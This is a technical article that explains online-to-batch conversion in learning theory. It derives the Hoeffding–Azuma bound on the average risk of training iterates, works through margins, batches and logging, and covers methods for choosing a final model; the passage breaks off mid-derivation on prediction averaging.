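# From training losses to generalisation bounds: Hoeffding–Azuma concentration and online-to-batch conversion

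## What the method proves and the terms it uses

Online-to-batch conversion is a technique from learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a program trained on past data will do well on new data. It applies to training that proceeds one step at a time. Each step fetches a new example, measures the current model's *loss* on it, and then adjusts the model. The loss is a number that is 0 for a perfect answer and larger for worse ones. A run of 10,000 steps produces 10,000 losses, which people usually plot as a curve to check that it goes down.

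The mean of the list plus a small margin gives an upper limit on the average loss that the models of that run would incur on new data. The margin depends only on the length of the list, the range of the losses and the chance of failure one is willing to accept. It comes from the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, which bounds how far the running total of a series of fair bets is likely to stray from zero. The losses must have a known upper limit, and the trainer must record each loss before the model learns from the example behind it. The result holds for models of any size and for any training algorithm.

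### One round of training

Let $n$ be the number of rounds and $h_{t-1}$ the model before round $t$. The run starts from an untrained model $h_0$. Each round goes as follows.

1. Everything that has happened so far settles two things: the model $h_{t-1}$ and the probability distribution $D_t$ of the next example.
2. An example $Z_t$ arrives from $D_t$.
3. The trainer records the loss $\ell(h_{t-1}, Z_t)$, a number between 0 and $b$.
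4. The learning algorithm uses $Z_t$, and anything it has stored from earlier rounds, to produce $h_t$.

In practice a round often brings a batch of $m$ examples, and the trainer records the mean of their losses under $h_{t-1}$.

The usual textbook setting is narrower. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) assumes the examples are drawn independently from a single distribution, which is the special case where $D_t$ never changes. The general form also covers a driving program whose steering affects what its camera films next, or a tutor who sets harder exercises as the pupil improves. In both cases, $D_t$ changes from round to round, partly because of what earlier models did. The proof still holds because it requires only that the past determines $D_t$ before $Z_t$ is drawn.

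Orabona points out that drawing examples with replacement from a stored data set minimises the average loss on that data set, whereas a single pass over fresh examples minimises the expected loss on the distribution they came from. In the first case, the whole data set is already part of the past, so $D_t$ is the uniform distribution over the stored examples. The theorem still holds when examples are reused this way, but it bounds the loss on the training set, which can be computed directly.

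### The vocabulary

The *iterates* are the successive models $h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_{n-1}$. A run of 10,000 rounds has 10,000 iterates, including the untrained model $h_0$. The model $h_n$ produced by the last update is not an iterate, because the run contains no loss for it.

An *online loss* is the loss of the current iterate on a new example, recorded before the update. For example, a weather forecaster records an online loss by forecasting a 70% chance of rain in the morning and scoring that forecast against the weather in the evening.

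The *risk* of a model is its expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution in question:

$$R_t(h) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D_t}\,[\ell(h, Z)].$$

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, a spam filter that misclassifies 3% of incoming emails has a risk of 0.03. We can't observe the risk directly, but the online loss gives a single noisy estimate of it.

The *history* before round $t$, written $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$, consists of all the examples and models so far, along with any random choices the algorithm has made. Probabilists call the growing sequence $\mathcal{F}_0, \mathcal{F}_1, \mathcal{F}_2, \ldots$ a *filtration*.

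A *martingale difference* is a random quantity whose expected value, given the history before it, is zero. The standard example is a fair bet. Orabona describes a gambler who bets on each toss of a fair coin and may choose the stake by any rule based only on earlier tosses. If the gambler doubles the stake after every loss, the size of the next gain or loss depends heavily on the past, so the gains are not independent. Under any such rule, though, each gain still has an expected value of zero given the earlier tosses. The gambler's running total is a *martingale*.

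Training produces the same structure. Write

$$X_t = R_t(h_{t-1}) - \ell(h_{t-1}, Z_t)$$

for the gap between the risk of the current iterate and the loss it actually incurs. Before $Z_t$ arrives, the history has already settled $h_{t-1}$ and $D_t$, so the expected value of the loss is exactly the risk and the expected value of $X_t$ is zero. The choice of model corresponds to the gambler's stake, and the new example corresponds to the coin.

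*Regret* measures the learner against a *comparator*, one fixed model from some class $\mathcal{G}$, chosen in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell(h_{t-1}, Z_t) - \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell(g, Z_t).$$

Orabona introduces regret with a guessing game. In each round an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference. Regret is the player's total loss minus the total loss from making the best single guess in every round. A player who always guesses the mean of the earlier numbers has a regret of at most $4 + 4\ln n$ after $n$ rounds, whatever the opponent does. Over 10,000 rounds that is at most about 41 in total, or 0.004 per round. The basic bound doesn't use regret, but comparing the learner with the best model in a class does.

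The last term is the *union bound*, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. If two statements each fail with probability at most 2.5%, both hold with probability at least 95%, whether or not they are independent. Arguments that use the inequality more than once add up the failure probabilities of each use in this way.

### Why the final model's training error will not do

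There is an older and simpler inequality for independent quantities, due to Hoeffding. Fix a model $h$, draw $n$ independent examples from $D$, and average its losses on them. The probability that the risk exceeds this average by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{b^2}\right).$$

The inequality holds for a model fixed independently of the examples, so it does not apply to the final model and its average training loss. The final model is a function of all $n$ examples. Its loss on the first example depends on that example twice, because the example is used both to train the model and to evaluate it.

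Suppose, as an extreme case, that the labels are coin flips, the inputs never repeat, and the learner stores each input with its label and answers "0" to any input it has not stored. After 10,000 examples its training error is zero. Hoeffding's inequality, wrongly applied to that training error, would put the learner's risk below 0.0122 with 95% confidence, when its true risk is one half.

The same learner's online losses reflect how well it predicts on new inputs, because the trainer records each loss before the learner can memorise the answer. Each input is new when it arrives, so the learner answers "0" and is wrong about half the time, and the average recorded loss is near 0.5.

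The online losses are generally not independent of one another, because a misleading early example can spoil the next few iterates and raise several losses in a row. The argument relies on a weaker property. *Beating the Hold-Out* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) points out that the earlier data may have influenced the current model, but they are independent of the next example used to test it. When $D_t$ changes, the argument needs even less than this independence, only that the prediction errors $X_t$ average zero given the history.

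One can also use the final model's training error to bound its error on new data, through a uniform bound, which holds for every model in the class at once and therefore for whichever one training selects. In *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms* (2001), Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile pointed out that tight uniform bounds are hard to obtain, that the model minimising the resulting criterion often takes a lot of computation to find, and that the whole computation usually has to be restarted when new data arrive.

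### The main result

Choose a failure probability $\delta$, say 0.05. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} R_t(h_{t-1}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell(h_{t-1}, Z_t) \;+\; b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The average risk of the iterates is at most the average online loss plus a margin that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of rounds. If each round has $m$ examples that are independent of each other given the history, $nm$ replaces $n$ under the root.

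For losses between 0 and 1, 10,000 rounds of one example each and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.0122. If a run has an average online loss of 0.31, the average risk of its iterates is therefore at most about 0.322. Reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 0.1% raises the margin only to 0.0186, but halving the margin takes four times as many rounds.

Other statements of the result often have a margin twice as large, $b\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues and Orabona both get this larger margin because they use only the fact that each $X_t$ lies between $-b$ and $b$, an interval of length $2b$. But once the history is given, the risk is fixed and $X_t$ can vary only within an interval of length $b$, which halves the margin. Blum and colleagues already had the smaller constant in 1999.

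The left-hand side is an average over many models, and it does not include $h_n$. A learner could therefore do well for 10,000 rounds and then ruin its model in the last update without affecting the inequality. Getting one usable predictor from the run takes a further step, and a rule for doing this is called an *online-to-batch conversion* in the strict sense. The simplest rule draws one round uniformly at random and uses that round's model, the *random iterate*. When $D_t$ never changes, the random iterate's expected loss on a new example equals the left-hand side.

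When $D_t$ changes, each iterate's risk is defined on the distribution of its own round. The bound then covers the situations that the models faced during the run, but it does not establish whether a finished model will face similar ones later.

### Where the method came from

The idea of extracting a good model from an online run goes back at least to Littlestone's *From On-Line to Batch Learning* (1989). Its method runs the online algorithm, keeps all the models used for prediction, tests each on further data and chooses the best. The analysis already used a martingale-type argument, applying Chernoff bounds (close relatives of Hoeffding's) to supermartingales, which are the running totals of bets that are fair or unfavourable. The method needs extra data because the examples set aside for testing are not used for training.

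Helmbold and Warmuth (1992) removed the need for a test set in *On Weak Learning*, a technical report whose journal version appeared in 1995. Their predictor receives labelled examples and one new input, picks a random round, and answers as the online learner would have answered if the new input had appeared in that round. They proved that its expected error equals the learner's expected total number of mistakes divided by the number of rounds. A learner that makes 300 mistakes on average in 10,000 rounds therefore gives a predictor with an expected error of 3%. This is an average over all possible runs. For a single run, Markov's inequality gives only the rather weak guarantee that the error rate has at most a 50% chance of reaching 6%.

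Blum and colleagues came to the problem from the practice of testing. Their method, *progressive validation*, trains a model on an initial portion of the data, tests it on the next example, adds that example to the training set, retrains, and repeats until the data run out. They showed that the resulting error estimate obeys the same Hoeffding bound as a conventional test set of the same size, even though every test example except the last is also used to train later models. They credited Littlestone with a detailed proof of a closely related version. They also proved that the variance of the estimate is no greater than that from testing the random iterate on a new set of that size. In a simulation with many yes-or-no features, only one of which predicted the label, progressive validation produced models with much lower true error than a conventional hold-out did, with each comparison repeated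 1,000 times. The gap was large because a few more training examples in such a task can raise accuracy from near chance to near perfect.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues published the form now in general use in 2001. Their central lemma is the inequality above for independent, identically distributed data, with the larger constant. It holds for any online algorithm and any bounded loss. The bound uses the loss of the actual run rather than the expected loss, so a run with lower loss has a better guarantee. From the lemma they derived high-probability bounds for single predictors without a separate validation set, and applied them to ridge regression and the Perceptron, an early algorithm for linear classification. The journal version, *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, 2004), extended the applications to kernel Perceptrons, which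 can separate classes with curved boundaries.

Researchers still cite the 2004 paper for the standard argument. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (2026) restates it in a few lines before improving on the uniform average over rounds. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) uses the same conversion but avoids the Hoeffding–Azuma step and bounds the accumulated excess loss more directly. The margin from the Hoeffding–Azuma step shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds.

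## Building the martingale and applying the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality

The proof that produces the square root fits on a page, but textbooks on online learning tend to omit it. Orabona states and applies the inequality without proving it, as does Hazan (2019) in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*.

Let $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ be martingale differences. Suppose that the history before round $t$ confines $X_t$ to an interval of width $w_t$. The endpoints of the interval may depend on the history, but the widths are constants. Then for any $\lambda > 0$,

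$$\Pr\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^n X_t \ge \lambda\right) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\lambda^2}{\sum_{t=1}^n w_t^2}\right).$$

Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted in the collected works of 1994) proved this inequality for independent terms. According to Vovk's *Hoeffding’s inequality in game-theoretic probability* (2007), the same paper also states the martingale version at the end of its second section. Azuma's *Weighted Sums of Certain Dependent Random Variables* (1967) derived a form of the martingale version while studying the long-run behaviour of weighted sums, and mathematicians now usually name the result after both Hoeffding and Azuma.

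### The gap between risk and online loss

In training, the martingale difference is the gap $X_t$ between the risk of the current iterate and its loss on the new example. The history fixes $h_{t-1}$ before $Z_t$ arrives, so

$$\mathbb{E}[X_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] = R_t(h_{t-1}) - \mathbb{E}[\ell(h_{t-1}, Z_t) \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] = R_t(h_{t-1}) - R_t(h_{t-1}) = 0.$$

The middle step fails for $h_t$, because $h_t$ depends on $Z_t$ and so is still random when the history stops at round $t-1$.

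Suppose a spam filter currently misclassifies 30% of incoming email, and each mistake has a loss of 1. With probability 0.7 it classifies the next email correctly, and the gap is $0.3 - 0 = 0.3$. With probability 0.3 it makes a mistake, and the gap is $0.3 - 1 = -0.7$. The mean gap is $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$.

Orabona's high-probability theorem assumes a deterministic learning algorithm, but the argument also works for a randomised one if its random choices carry no information about the examples still to come. Dropout, which switches off a random part of a neural network at each step, meets this condition. If the program draws the random pattern independently of the new example, the network with those parts switched off is the model $h_{t-1}$ for that round.

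Let $S_t = X_1 + \cdots + X_t$. Hazan and Orabona apply the inequality to this martingale. Since $S_n/n$ equals the average risk of the iterates minus their average online loss, the bound requires only an upper limit on $S_n$.

The average loss and the average risk come from the same run, and both can differ a great deal between runs. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues remark that the average risk is unlikely to settle near the expected average loss without strong assumptions about the algorithm. A learner might, for instance, commit after the first example to a model with risk 0.1 if that example is positive and risk 0.5 if it is negative. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected average loss is about 0.3, but no long run has an average loss near 0.3. Within each run, though, the average loss stays close to the average risk, and the inequality bounds the gap between them.

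### Hoeffding's lemma for one round

One way to control $S_n$ is through its variance. A quantity confined to an interval of width $b$ has variance at most $b^2/4$, and the covariances between different rounds are zero, so the standard deviation of $S_n/n$ is at most $b/(2\sqrt{n})$. For $b = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this is 0.005. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, then gives a margin of 0.022 at 95% confidence. At 99.9% confidence the margin is 0.158, which is too wide for most purposes.

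The exponential method gives much tighter tail bounds than Chebyshev's inequality. Hazan illustrates this with a random walk of $T$ fair steps of size 1. The chance of ending at least $c\sqrt{T}$ from the start is at most $1/c^2$ by Chebyshev's inequality and at most $2e^{-c^2/2}$ by the exponential method. At $c = 4$, the bounds are 6.25% and 0.07%.

The method rests on Hoeffding's lemma. If $X$ has mean zero and lies between $u$ and $v$, with $w = v - u$, then for every real number $s$

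$$\mathbb{E}[e^{sX}] \le e^{s^2 w^2/8}.$$

To prove it, note that the curve $e^{sx}$ bends upwards, so between $u$ and $v$ it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints:

$$e^{sx} \le \frac{v-x}{w}\,e^{su} + \frac{x-u}{w}\,e^{sv}.$$

Now take the expected value of both sides. Because $X$ has mean zero, the terms in $x$ drop out, and with $p = -u/w$ the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{sX}] \le (1-p)\,e^{su} + p\,e^{sv}.$$

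The right-hand side is the exact value for a bet that pays $v$ with probability $p$ and $u$ otherwise, so two-outcome bets such as the spam filter's are the worst case.

It remains to bound this expression. Put $y = sw$. Its logarithm is

$$L(y) = -py + \ln(1 - p + p e^{y}).$$

Both $L$ and its first derivative are zero at $y = 0$. The second derivative is $q(1-q)$, where $q = pe^y/(1-p+pe^y)$ lies between 0 and 1, so the second derivative is at most $1/4$. Taylor's theorem then gives $L(y) \le y^2/8 = s^2w^2/8$, which proves the lemma. Vovk gives essentially this proof.

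For the filter above, with $s = 1$, the expected value of $e^{sX}$ is $0.3\,e^{-0.7} + 0.7\,e^{0.3} \approx 1.094$, which is below the lemma's bound of $e^{1/8} \approx 1.133$.

Course notes from Carnegie Mellon University derive the 8 by reweighting the distribution of $X$ in proportion to $e^{\theta x}$. The second derivative of $\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\theta X}]$ is the variance of $X$ under the reweighted distribution. Reweighting cannot move $X$ outside its interval, so this variance is still at most $w^2/4$. Integrating twice introduces a factor of $1/2$, which turns the 4 into an 8.

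### From one round to the whole run

In the training problem the loss lies between 0 and $b$, so once the history is given, $X_t$ lies between $R_t(h_{t-1}) - b$ and $R_t(h_{t-1})$. This interval has width $b$. Applying the lemma with the history held fixed gives

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{sX_t} \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] \le e^{s^2b^2/8}.$$

For independent gaps, the expected value of $e^{sS_n}$ would split at once into a product of $n$ factors. Here an early example influences later models and therefore later gaps, so the proof removes the rounds one at a time, starting with the last. The history before round $n$ determines $S_{n-1}$, which lets its factor come outside the inner expectation:

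$$\mathbb{E}[e^{sS_n}] = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{sS_{n-1}}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{sX_n} \mid \mathcal{F}_{n-1}]\big] \le e^{s^2b^2/8}\;\mathbb{E}[e^{sS_{n-1}}].$$

The same step applied to round $n-1$, then to round $n-2$ and so on down to round 1, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{sS_n}] \le e^{ns^2b^2/8}.$$

Markov's inequality turns this into a probability. A non-negative quantity reaches $k$ times its mean with probability at most $1/k$. For $s > 0$, the total $S_n$ is at least $n\varepsilon$ exactly when $e^{sS_n}$ is at least $e^{sn\varepsilon}$, so

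$$\Pr(S_n \ge n\varepsilon) \le \exp\!\left(-sn\varepsilon + \frac{ns^2b^2}{8}\right).$$

This holds for every positive $s$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $s = 4\varepsilon/b^2$, where the exponent equals $-2n\varepsilon^2/b^2$. Doubling this $s$ makes the exponent zero and gives only the trivial bound of 1. The best $s$ depends only on $\varepsilon$ and $b$, so choosing it requires no information from the run.

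Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/b^2}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving gives the margin

$$\varepsilon = b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the margin stated earlier for the average risk of the iterates.

Vovk presents the argument as a betting game. Before each round a forecaster announces an interval for the next number and a price equal to its expected value, and a sceptic buys or sells tickets that pay out that number. Vovk shows that a sceptic who starts with 1 unit of money can always hold at least

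$$M_t = \exp\!\left(sS_t - \frac{ts^2b^2}{8}\right)$$

after round $t$, in the notation used here. If $S_n$ reaches $n\varepsilon$, the sceptic has multiplied the stake by $e^{2n\varepsilon^2/b^2}$, and at fair prices that has a probability of at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/b^2}$. The forecaster never has to supply a full probability distribution for the next number. The proof uses only its mean and its range, and this is why the data distribution can change from round to round without affecting the margin.

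The betting game also shows that the same failure probability covers the event that $S_t$ reaches $n\varepsilon$ at any time up to round $n$, because a sceptic who sees this happen early can stop betting and keep the money. Azuma's second lemma similarly bounds the largest partial sum, with an extra factor of 8.

### Why published margins differ by a factor of two

Azuma's version assumes only that $X_t$ lies between $-K$ and $K$. The straight line through those endpoints gives

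$$e^{sx} \le \cosh(sK) + \frac{x}{K}\sinh(sK).$$

The second term has mean zero, and $\cosh(sK) \le e^{s^2K^2/2}$. This is the same bound Hoeffding's lemma gives for an interval of width $2K$, since $(2K)^2/8 = K^2/2$.

Azuma's first lemma multiplies the $n$ straight-line bounds together and expands the product, instead of working backwards through the rounds. Every term containing an $X_t$ then has zero expectation as long as products of distinct $X_t$ have mean zero, which is a weaker condition than being martingale differences. This argument relies on the endpoints $-K$ and $K$ not depending on the history.

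Lemma 1 of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues takes this symmetric form with $K = b$, and the margin is

$$b\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

twice the one derived above. Both bounds are correct, but the larger one allows for gaps that cannot occur. The spam filter with a 30% error rate has a gap of either 0.3 or −0.7. If it improves to 20%, the next gap is either 0.2 or −0.8. The interval slides as the filter learns, but its width stays at 1. For the gap to reach +1, the filter would need a risk of 1 and would still have to classify the email correctly, which has probability zero.

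With the looser constant, reaching the same margin takes four times as many rounds. If the number of rounds stays the same and the tighter calculation gives a failure rate of at most 5%, the looser one guarantees only that the rate is at most 47%.

Some martingales do need the larger constant. A gambler who stakes $b$ on each toss of a fair coin either gains or loses $b$, so the interval has width $2b$. Dekel and Mohan (2011), in *Doob Martingales and online learning*, give both constants and reserve the smaller one for *Doob martingales*, which track the expected value of one final quantity as information about it arrives. This distinction doesn't work, because every martingale that ends after $n$ rounds is the Doob martingale of its own last value, including the gambler's winnings. For a single toss with a stake of 1, their formula for Doob martingales would put the chance of winning 1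 at no more than $e^{-2}$, about 13.5%, but the true chance is 50%.

The width of the interval given the history justifies the smaller constant. The lecture's bound for online learning is still correct because Dekel and Mohan assume losses between 0 and $c$, which confines each gap to an interval of width $c$.

### The margin over 10,000 rounds

Suppose a classifier makes 1,200 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, each scored before the update. Its average online loss is 0.12, with $b = 1$. For $\delta = 0.05$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 2.996, and the margins are

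$$\sqrt{\frac{2.996}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.0122 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2.996}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0245.$$

The tighter calculation gives an upper bound of 0.1322 on the average risk of the iterates, and the looser one gives 0.1445. The table lists the corresponding bounds for other run lengths with the same average online loss.

| Rounds | Margin using width $b$ | Bound on average risk | Margin using only $\lvert X_t\rvert \le b$ | Bound on average risk |
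|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0387 | 0.1587 | 0.0774 | 0.1974 |
| 10,000 | 0.0122 | 0.1322 | 0.0245 | 0.1445 |
| 100,000 | 0.0039 | 0.1239 | 0.0077 | 0.1277 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.1212 | 0.0024 | 0.1224 |

Hoeffding's lemma bounds each gap as if it had the largest variance possible on its interval, so inequalities that use the actual variance can give smaller margins when mistakes are rare.

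The 5% failure probability applies once, to the whole run. Although the average involves 10,000 models, the inequality bounds a single random number, $S_n$, so it needs no union bound over rounds. If we instead bounded each round separately, a union bound would leave each round's single observation a failure probability of $0.05/10{,}000$. The margin for each round would be $\sqrt{\ln(200{,}000)/2}$, about 2.47, which is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1.

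Some iterates may still have a risk far above 0.1322, as long as others are far enough below.

The trainer must also fix $n$ before the run. Suppose someone plans 10,000 rounds but stops after 5,000 because the curve looks good. The formula with $n = 5{,}000$ would give a margin of 0.0173, but it does not cover a stopping time chosen by looking at the losses. The stronger form of the inequality covers this case because, with 95% probability, the running total stays below $10{,}000 \times 0.01224 \approx 122.4$ throughout the planned run. The margin at round 5,000 is therefore $122.4/5{,}000$, or about 0.0245.

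### Batches, unequal ranges and two-sided bounds

When each round brings $m$ examples, the model stays the same while the trainer scores all of them. One can then add the examples to the history one at a time. If they are independent given the history before the round, each example's loss still has the risk as its mean after the earlier ones in the batch are known. The sum now has $nm$ terms, each confined to an interval of width $b$, and the margin becomes

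$$b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2nm}}.$$

For 10,000 rounds of 32 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.0022.

Examples in a batch are often related, such as when all 32 are passages from one document. The safe course is then to treat the batch mean as a single loss between 0 and $b$, with its conditional mean as the risk. The margin returns to 0.0122 because the run contains only 10,000 separate draws. Batch normalisation, a common neural network component, rescales each example using statistics of the whole batch. If it is active during scoring, one example's loss depends on the others even when the examples are independent, so the batch mean should again be treated as a single loss.

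Losses may also have different ranges in different rounds. If the loss in round $t$ lies between 0 and $b_t$, the backwards argument produces a factor of $e^{s^2b_t^2/8}$ for that round, and the margin for the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}\sum_{t=1}^n b_t^2}.$$

MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the same sum of squared ranges for independent variables. In effect, the root mean square of the ranges replaces $b$. Suppose half of 10,000 exercises have a maximum loss of 1 and the other half a maximum of 3. The root mean square is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, and the margin is 0.0274. Using the largest range, 3, for every exercise would give 0.0367, which is valid but larger than necessary. Using the average range, 2, would give 0.0245, which is too small.

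Vovk adds that the individual ranges need not be known at the start if the sum of their squares is known. A tutor could therefore choose each exercise's maximum loss in response to the pupil's progress, as long as the squares of these maximum losses add up to a total fixed in advance.

The same formula covers weighted averages. If the weights $a_t$ are fixed in advance and add up to 1, the weighted gap in round $t$ has a range of $a_tb$, and the margin is $b\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)\sum_t a_t^2/2}$. Someone who expects the early models to be poor can give the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds a weight of zero and equal weights to the rest. This removes the early losses from the average and raises the margin only from 0.0122 to 0.0129.

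Everything so far limits how far the risk can lie above the recorded losses. The same proof applied to $-X_t$ limits how far it can lie below them. To have both at once with probability $1-\delta$, one gives each direction a failure probability of $\delta/2$, and the margin becomes

$$b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In the example this is 0.0136, so the average risk lies between 0.1064 and 0.1336. This uses a union bound over only two events.

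Hazan and Orabona have $\ln(2/\delta)$ in their theorems because they apply the inequality twice, once to the learner and once to the model they compare it with. A $\ln(2/\delta)$ in a published bound therefore does not always mean that the bound is two-sided. An upper limit on the learner's average risk alone needs only $\ln(1/\delta)$.

### What to log during training

Computing the bound requires only the sum of the online losses, the number of rounds and examples included in that sum, the range $b$ and the failure probability $\delta$. Two running totals are enough for the data, and there is no need to store the models.

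Most training programs record the current model's loss on a batch before using that batch to update the weights, so the training curve of a single pass over fresh data is usually a record of online losses. A program that reports the loss after the update needs an extra line of code to record it beforehand.

The log must also record the bounded loss. If the training loss has no upper limit, the trainer can cap each example's loss at $b$ and record the mean of the capped losses next to the usual figure. Capping the batch mean instead can give a different number. With two losses of 0 and 10 and a cap of 4, the mean of the capped losses is 2, but capping the mean of 5 gives 4. The mean of the capped losses can't be computed later unless the individual losses were saved.

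Many programs write to the log only every 100 steps. The bound still holds if the schedule is fixed in advance, but $n$ then counts only the logged rounds, and the bound covers only the models from those rounds. With 100 logged rounds out of 10,000 and one example in each, the margin is 0.122 instead of 0.0122. A smoothed curve is a poor substitute for the raw record, because smoothing weights the rounds unequally and the weights are often unknown.

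Engineers sometimes respond to a sudden jump in the loss by returning to an earlier saved model and skipping some data. The martingale argument still holds, because the history determines which model comes next. But the losses from the abandoned rounds must stay in both the sum and the count. Deleting them because they were high selects rounds by their outcomes, so the remaining gaps no longer average zero.

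Finally, the log should record which examples the program used in each round and how it chose them. The losses alone do not show whether an example was new to the model, or whether the examples in a batch were independent draws. Without this, a reader cannot tell which distribution the risk refers to, or whether to divide by $n$ or by $nm$.

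## Choosing which model to output

The inequality bounds the average risk of the iterates, but a user needs one model. For the classifier that made 1,200 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, the average risk is at most 0.1322 with 95% confidence, yet some of its 10,000 models may have a much higher risk. We assume for now that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution $D$, so each model $h$ has a single risk $R(h)$. Some of the methods below fail when a model's outputs change the data it receives.

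### Drawing one round at random

The random iterate is the model $h_{I-1}$ from a round $I$ drawn uniformly from 1 to $n$. Averaged over the draw, its risk is

$$\mathbb{E}_I[R(h_{I-1})] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n R(h_{t-1}).$$

This equality is exact and holds for any bounded loss and any learning algorithm. Because $I$ doesn't depend on the data, a program can save memory by drawing it before training starts and storing only the model it selects. Training must still run to the end, since the bound uses the losses from every round.

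The 95% confidence applies only to the data, meaning that the average risk exceeds the bound in at most 5% of runs. Drawing a model at random adds a second source of chance, because the draw can pick a bad model even in a good run. If the average risk is at most 0.1445, the looser of the two bounds for this classifier, then by Markov's inequality the drawn model has a risk above 0.289 with probability at most one half. The tighter bound of 0.1322 lowers that threshold to 0.264. Adding the 5% failure probability for the data leaves only 45% confidence that the drawn model's risk is at most 0.264. Reducing the draw's share of the failure probability to 5% would require a threshold of 20 times the bound on the average, or 2.64, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

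A learner that alternates between a perfect model and one with a risk of 0.264 comes close to this worst case. Most learners vary less, and outside knowledge can tighten the bound. For example, if label noise keeps every model's risk at 0.10 or more, the excess over 0.10 averages at most 0.0322. By Markov's inequality, a randomly drawn model then has a risk above 0.164 with probability at most one half.

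Orabona describes a predictor that picks a round at random for each input and predicts with the iterate from that round. Over many inputs, its error rate approaches the average risk of the iterates, so it doesn't depend on a single draw. However, the user has to store every iterate, and the same input can get different predictions at different times.

A cheaper repair is to draw several models and test them on fresh data. The chance that seven independent draws all exceed twice the average risk is at most $2^{-7}$, or 0.8%. Let $g_1, \ldots, g_k$ be the drawn models and $\hat g$ the one with the lowest average loss on $v$ fresh validation examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the validation examples,

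$$R(\hat g) \le \min_{j} R(g_j) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln((k+1)/\delta)}{2v}}.$$

The $k+1$ counts the $k$ ways a model's validation loss could fall too far below its risk, plus the one way the best model's validation loss could rise too far above its risk. With seven draws, 10,000 validation examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is 0.032, so the chosen model's risk is at most 0.296. The total failure probability is 10.8%, the sum of 5% for the training data, 0.8% for the draws and 5% for the validation.

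More draws lower the bound a lot, because the validation term grows only with the logarithm of $k$. With 49 draws, the chance that every model exceeds 1.1 times the average is below 1%. The validation term rises to 0.037, but the bound falls to 0.183.

The validation losses alone bound the selected model's risk. If the best of seven models errs on 11% of the validation examples, its risk is at most 0.126 with 95% confidence. The online losses are useful earlier, because they bound the number of models one must draw to find a good candidate.

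### Leaving out the early models

Giving the early rounds zero weight means drawing the model only from the last $w$ rounds, and the margin becomes $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2w)}$. Suppose the classifier made 60 of its 1,200 mistakes in the last 1,000 rounds. Then the average risk over that window is at most $0.06 + 0.0387 = 0.0987$, compared with 0.1322 for the whole run.

The trainer must choose the window before seeing the losses, or else use a bound that holds for every possible window. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, in *Improved Risk Tail Bounds for On-Line Algorithms* (2005), prove such a bound by dividing the failure probability among all $n$ starting points. Doing the same with Hoeffding–Azuma raises the margin from 0.0387 to 0.0781 and the bound to 0.138, which is worse than using the whole run. If the trainer instead chooses among ten windows fixed in advance, the margin is 0.0515 and the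 bound is 0.1115.

A window gives every model inside it the same weight. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* instead gives more weight to models that perform well, and its expected risk is never higher than that of a uniform draw. It tests each iterate from the first half of the run on a different example from the second half. For a loss of 0 or 1, it then draws uniformly from the iterates that got their example right, or from all of them if none did. For other losses, each iterate stays in the draw with probability one minus its loss. Iterates from the second half keep the probability they would have in a uniform draw.

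If half of the early iterates have a risk of 0.3 and the other half 0.1, a uniform draw among them has an expected risk of 0.20, and the weighted draw has 0.1875. The early iterates receive only half of the total probability, so the reduction in expected risk over the whole run is about 0.006. This reduction is roughly proportional to the variance of the risks, so it disappears when all the models have the same risk.

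The same work proves that, without further assumptions, no rule that skips the extra tests and favours iterates with low online losses can match the uniform draw in every case. In a two-round example, the first model has a risk of 1/2. The second has a risk of 1/4 if the first gets its example right and 3/4 if it doesn't. A uniform draw from the two models has an expected risk of 0.5. Choosing the model with the lower online loss, and breaking ties by a coin toss, has an expected risk of 0.531. This rule does worse because it chooses the first model too often when that model gets its example right by luck, although the second model is then better.

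### Averaging the predictions

Some models output numbers, such as probabilities or temperatures. One can average these outputs over the run:

$$\bar h(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n h_{t-1}(x).$$

If the loss is convex in the prediction, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points, Jensen's inequality applies: the loss of the average prediction is at most the average of the losses. Taking expected values gives

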